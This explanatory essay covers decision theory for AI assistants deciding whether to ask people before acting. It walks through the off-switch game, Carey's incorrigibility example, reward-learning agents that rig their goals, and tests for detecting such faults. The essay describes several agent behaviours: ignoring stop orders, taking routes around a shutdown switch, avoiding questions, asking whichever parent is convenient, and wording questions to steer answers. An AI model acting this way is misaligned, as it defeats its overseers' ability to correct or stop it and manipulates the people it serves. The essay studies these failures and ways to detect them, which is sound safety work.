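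The choice between VoI and minimax regret depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose the assistant has 200 folders, believes H2 has a probability of 0.1% for each, and loses 1 point per question. It deletes them all without asking if it uses VoI, but asks about every folder and loses 200 points if it uses minimax regret. If the 0.1% is right, those questions prevent an average loss of only 0.001 × 200 × 48 = 9.6 points. But if the true figure is 20%, an assistant using VoI destroys about 40 folders that matter and loses about 1,920 points. Asking about every folder is better if H2 is true for more than 2.1% of them, the threshold calculated earlier.

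## Unreliable answers and incentives not to ask

Most of the calculations so far assume that the family answers correctly. But people skim messages, forget what a folder holds, or reply before they have made up their minds. Suppose the answer to "Do records matter?" is right 90% of the time, whatever the truth is. The family will say "yes" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A "yes" raises the probability of H2 only to 0.69, and a "no" lowers it to 0.03. The assistant should still move the folder after a "yes" and delete it after a "no", which gives an expected score of 8.36. The question's value of information (VoI) falls from 2.8 to 1.56.

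Without an answer, the assistant would move the folder, so asking helps only when a "no" leads it to delete the folder instead. Let a be the probability that the answer is right. A correct "no" has probability 0.8a and gains 3.5 points on average, while a wrong "no" has probability 0.2(1 − a) and loses 48. The VoI is therefore

0.8a × 3.5 − 0.2(1 − a) × 48 = 12.4a − 9.6,

which reaches zero when a is about 77%. If answers are less reliable than that, the assistant should move the folder whatever the family says, and the VoI is exactly 0. (Answers that were nearly always wrong would be useful again, because the assistant could reverse them.)

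| Share of answers that are right | VoI | Gain if the assistant believes every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 0 | −0.30 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.92 |

If an assistant takes every answer as true, it can do worse by asking than by not asking, even if the question takes no one's time. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly.

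A mistaken "no" also does more harm than a mistaken "yes", so an assistant should check a "no" more carefully. The question loses 0.96 points of its value if a tenth of the families that care about records say they don't, but only 0.28 if a tenth of the families that don't care say they do. If each answer is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent, one answer is worth nothing, but deleting only after two "no" answers gains 0.975 points. The errors may not be independent, though. A family that thinks the folder holds old holiday plans will make the same mistake twice, and a short list of file names would help it more than hearing the question again.

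### A person who presses the switch by mistake

In the off-switch game, a machine never loses by waiting for the approval of a person who always judges correctly, but it can lose by waiting if the person makes mistakes. In the earlier example, the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. If the person misjudges it 10% of the time, waiting has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 8.05. Acting at once scores 8.5, so a machine that maximizes expected score will act without waiting. The more confident the machine is, the fewer mistakes it takes for waiting to score lower than acting at once.

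| Probability that the action is good | Error rate above which waiting is worse than acting |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05% |

Waiting is worse than acting only when the person stops good actions too often. If the person never stops a good action but allows every bad one, waiting scores 8.5, the same as acting.

If the machine treated the switch as advice, it would avoid the loss but defeat the purpose of the switch. With a 10% error rate, an order to stop lowers the probability that the action is good from 0.9 to 0.5. The action still has an expected score of 2.5, so the machine would go ahead despite the order.

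Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the machine's incentive to wait, assuming that its belief about the action's worth, U, is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the gain from the person being more likely to allow better actions. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the person overruled it at random. The machine should wait when Δ is positive, which requires that the machine be uncertain enough and the person's judgment be good enough.

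A designer could try to keep the machine deferential by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Whether deference is too fragile

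In the toddler example, the person is fallible and the machine is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a machine with an error in its own reward function. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine treats the risky action as worth 2 or 54. The faulty machine ranks the risky action above the safe one either way, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the average score by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

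A switch that the machine may choose to ignore doesn't help. If the machine is hard-wired to obey, the person can order the safe action and press the switch when the machine disobeys, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty machine that can take a route on which the switch doesn't work will take it. Carey tries two remedies:

- A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound machine shut down, so it does nothing useful.
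- A reward equal to what the machine would have expected by continuing works if avoiding the switch is slightly costly. It fails if avoiding the switch is slightly profitable, for example because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that any method fails if someone builds it wrongly, and that the proofs still hold for a machine with a correct model. Carey answers that a shutdown button exists for when everything else has gone wrong. One small module is also easier to check than every probability and score in a machine's model of human values. This seems right for serious and irreversible harm, because a machine can't use its own calculations to allow for an error in them, even though it can allow for a person's mistakes if it has an accurate estimate of how often they occur.

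Some newer proposals build deference in instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obedience and keeping the switch available above the task, so no benefit from the task can outweigh them. It proves that this works for a single step, and that neither such deference nor overall benefit to people implies the other. In the example with a 10% error rate, a machine that always waited would score 0.45 points less per action than one that bypassed the person. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses when to use people's limited capacity for oversight.

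During a long job, if the family says "stop" when the assistant proposes deleting a folder, the assistant may infer that they object to deleting the folder but would still welcome moving it. It then has a reason to keep running and propose the move. Giving the family a separate reply for "not that, but carry on" lets "stop" mean that the assistant should stop altogether.

### An agent that gains by not asking

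Some learning systems have a reason not to ask even when the answer would help. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot in a small grid that must find out whether it should be a banker or a doctor. It can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Until the robot asks a parent, its reward function is the average of the banker's and the doctor's. After that, its reward function is whichever one the first parent it asked chose.

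Suppose the robot knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asks, only the stethoscope will count. If it doesn't ask, the money counts for half its value of 10, so the robot goes straight to the money and calculates its reward as 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its true reward by the parents' standard is −0.1. The corrected robot described below goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

A Bayesian agent with fixed hypotheses would not behave this way. If it treated the parents' answer as evidence about the right career and knew what they would say, it would be certain before asking that the right career was doctor. A Bayesian agent's belief before asking equals the average of its possible beliefs afterwards, so it can't expect to shift its belief in a convenient direction by choosing whether to ask. For Armstrong and colleagues' robot, the answer determines the goal rather than providing evidence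 about it. The robot's weights are half and half before it asks, even though it knows that asking will change them to zero and one.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to end up with. Let R̄(h) be the average reward function that the process assigns after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of R̄(h) is the same for every policy the agent could follow. It is *uninfluenceable*, a stronger property, if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it.

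An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. The agent is still equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

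A riggable process can also lead to pointless questions. In another version of the career example, the robot knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It walks to its mother, gets the answer it expected, and returns for the money, earning 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going directly to the money. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some assignment of reward functions will make the agent choose a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every reward function it might learn.

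Their correction defines the reward function as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed a default policy. They compare this to a goal written in an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write there in an hour can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to pursue the goal that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. In the grid, the default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right career is whatever she would say.

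The correction has a major drawback. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Choosing the mother as the default is a judgment about whose view matters. If a family later changes its mind, the assistant may still pursue what the family would have said at the start. The experiments used a grid with only 12 squares, so they show that these incentives can arise but not how often they do in language-model agents.

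### Wording and the choice of options

Even when an assistant doesn't choose whom to ask, it can influence the answer by how it words the question. Suppose it writes, "These are just old files. Shall I clear them?", and half of the families that care about records agree without looking. Even if every other family answers correctly, an assistant that follows the replies gains 2.8 points from correct answers and loses 0.5 × 9.6 = 4.8 from wrong ones, so it does 2 points worse than if it had moved the folder without asking. If the wording instead leads half of the families that don't care to ask to keep a copy, asking still gains 1.4 points.

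A Bayesian assistant that knew how wording affected replies would avoid the leading question because it is less informative than a neutral one. An assistant that takes whatever the family says as its goal is more worrying. If it expects the leading question to produce "only space matters" and the neutral one to produce "records matter", it will prefer the leading question, because it can then count 10 points for deletion instead of 8 for storage. If the family does care about its records, the true score for deletion is −40.

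The options a question offers also affect how much it is worth and how the assistant should interpret the answer. If the assistant asks, "Should I move this folder or leave it?", the family will choose moving under all three hypotheses, so the question is worth nothing, and the choice doesn't show that the family most wants the folder moved. "Should I delete this folder or leave it?" is worth the full 2.8 points, because only a family that cares about records would choose to leave it. If the family does choose that, the assistant should still move the folder, which scores 8 under H2, rather than leave it, which scores 0.

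In Merker and colleagues' robot study, people's new demonstrations helped only when the request named the neglected feature, which is some evidence that the form of a request matters. But the effect was small and was measured in only 12 people, so it can't show how much wording affects answers to ordinary questions.

### People who are still finding out what they want

Sometimes the family can't give the right answer because it doesn't know yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns what they like by trying things. Each of several options has an unknown average reward. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot chooses that option or a different one, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees the suggestions but not the rewards.

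If the person already knew their preferences and usually suggested the best option, the robot could simply choose whatever they suggested most often. This can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose one option is familiar and the other is new, and the person suggests whichever has been better so far. After one disappointing try of the new option, they suggest the familiar one. Once the familiar option is also their most frequent suggestion, the robot chooses it forever, and the person never discovers that the new option is better on average. The robot can avoid this by sometimes trying each option, but less and less often, if the person's most frequent suggestion is the option that has done best so far.

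In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, Chan and colleagues trained robots to help people who learned in different ways. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward compared with no help. Each success was worth 1 point.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
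| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options according to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Follows a psychological model of human choice | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When a robot assumed that a learner already knew the rewards, the result was worse than no help in four of the five cases. In a separate test, a robot that made this mistake watched five choices and ended with a worse estimate of the rewards than it started with for three of the five learners. The learner who repeated successes and switched after failures did poorly alone but was the easiest to help, because each of their suggestions revealed whether the last option had succeeded.

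All the people in these experiments followed simple programs. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, the study's first author still argues that people often learn their preferences through experience, and that ignoring this can do lasting harm. But he thinks the setting may be too simple to be interesting, regrets the lack of real human data, and says it isn't obvious how to build the idea into practical systems.

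As a modest step, the AI could help the family find out what is in the archive before asking them to decide. If nobody has opened the folder for years, their answer may be right only 75% of the time and so be worth nothing. If seeing a list of the contents raised that to 95%, the answer would be worth 2.18 points. Answers also lose value as they age, because a 10% chance that the family has since changed its mind has the same effect on the calculation as a 10% chance that the answer was wrong.

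### People who disagree

Suppose the father cares only about space and his daughter cares about the records. If the assistant treats their answers as evidence about a single family preference, it will mistake disagreement for error. If it asks three family members and considers each answer 90% reliable, two "no" answers and one "yes" lower the probability of H2 to 0.03, and it deletes the daughter's papers even though nobody gave a wrong answer.

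It would do better to give each person their own scores. Deletion is worth 10 to the father and −40 to the daughter, while storage is worth 8 to each. Storage is therefore the better choice unless a point for the father counts for more than 24 points for the daughter. If only one of them has the right to decide, and each is equally likely to have it, learning who does would be worth 1 point. Neither calculation determines whether the daughter's loss should count when the drive belongs to her father. The family has to decide that, preferably before a particular folder gives either of them a reason to favor one answer.

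An assistant can also steer the answer by choosing whom to ask. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' tests, a robot asked a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The researchers defined the mother's answer as the correct one, but the robot accepted either parent's. It asked the father because he was nearer, and gave itself an average score of 5.2. Its true average was 2.45, because it pursued the wrong career whenever the parents disagreed. The corrected robot walked further to ask the mother and scored 5.0.

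### Finding these faults in logs and tests

A reviewer can estimate how reliable answers are by asking some people the same question again later. If errors are independent and each answer is right with probability a, two answers will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². That is 82% when answers are right 90% of the time, and 65% at the accuracy where the question about records becomes worthless. People may repeat a mistake, which can make their answers look more reliable than they are. If answers differ more often after a longer gap, people may be changing their minds or learning.

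To detect leading questions, the reviewer can randomize the wording and the order of options. A large difference in replies between versions would show that the form of the question is affecting them. The logs should also record who answered, what the options were, and who else the assistant could have asked. The reviewer can then ask a second family member a sample of the same questions to check whether the assistant tends to ask whoever is most likely to agree with its plan.

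Steering can also show up in the assistant's stated probabilities. Over many questions, its average probability for H2 before asking should be close to its average afterwards. Suppose the average falls from 20% to 12% over 200 questions about different folders. If answers are reliable, chance alone would usually change the average by only about 3 points. The larger drop could come from steering, but it could also come from a language model that updates its probabilities badly.

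When the assistant decides not to ask, a reviewer has no replies to examine. The reviewer can get some by making the assistant ask in a random sample of those cases. If it had given H2 a probability of 1% in each case, 200 extra questions should reveal about two families that care about their records. Finding twenty such families would mean that the assistant was skipping questions it needed to ask, though perhaps only because its probabilities were wrong.

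A simulation can distinguish an agent that avoids asking from one that makes poor estimates. The tester gives the agent a completely reliable forecast of what the person would say, records what it plans to do, then gives it the actual reply. If the agent treats answers as evidence, its plan should stay the same, because the reply adds no information. Armstrong and colleagues' robot would change its plan, heading for the money after the forecast and for the stethoscope after the reply.

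Testing whether an agent obeys stop orders requires a faulty agent as well as a sound one. Following Carey's example, a tester can reverse the sign of part of the reward function in a simulation and check whether the agent still stops on command. The test should also include a route that avoids the stop switch and is slightly quicker than the normal one, because an agent that obeys every stop order it receives may still act to avoid receiving them.
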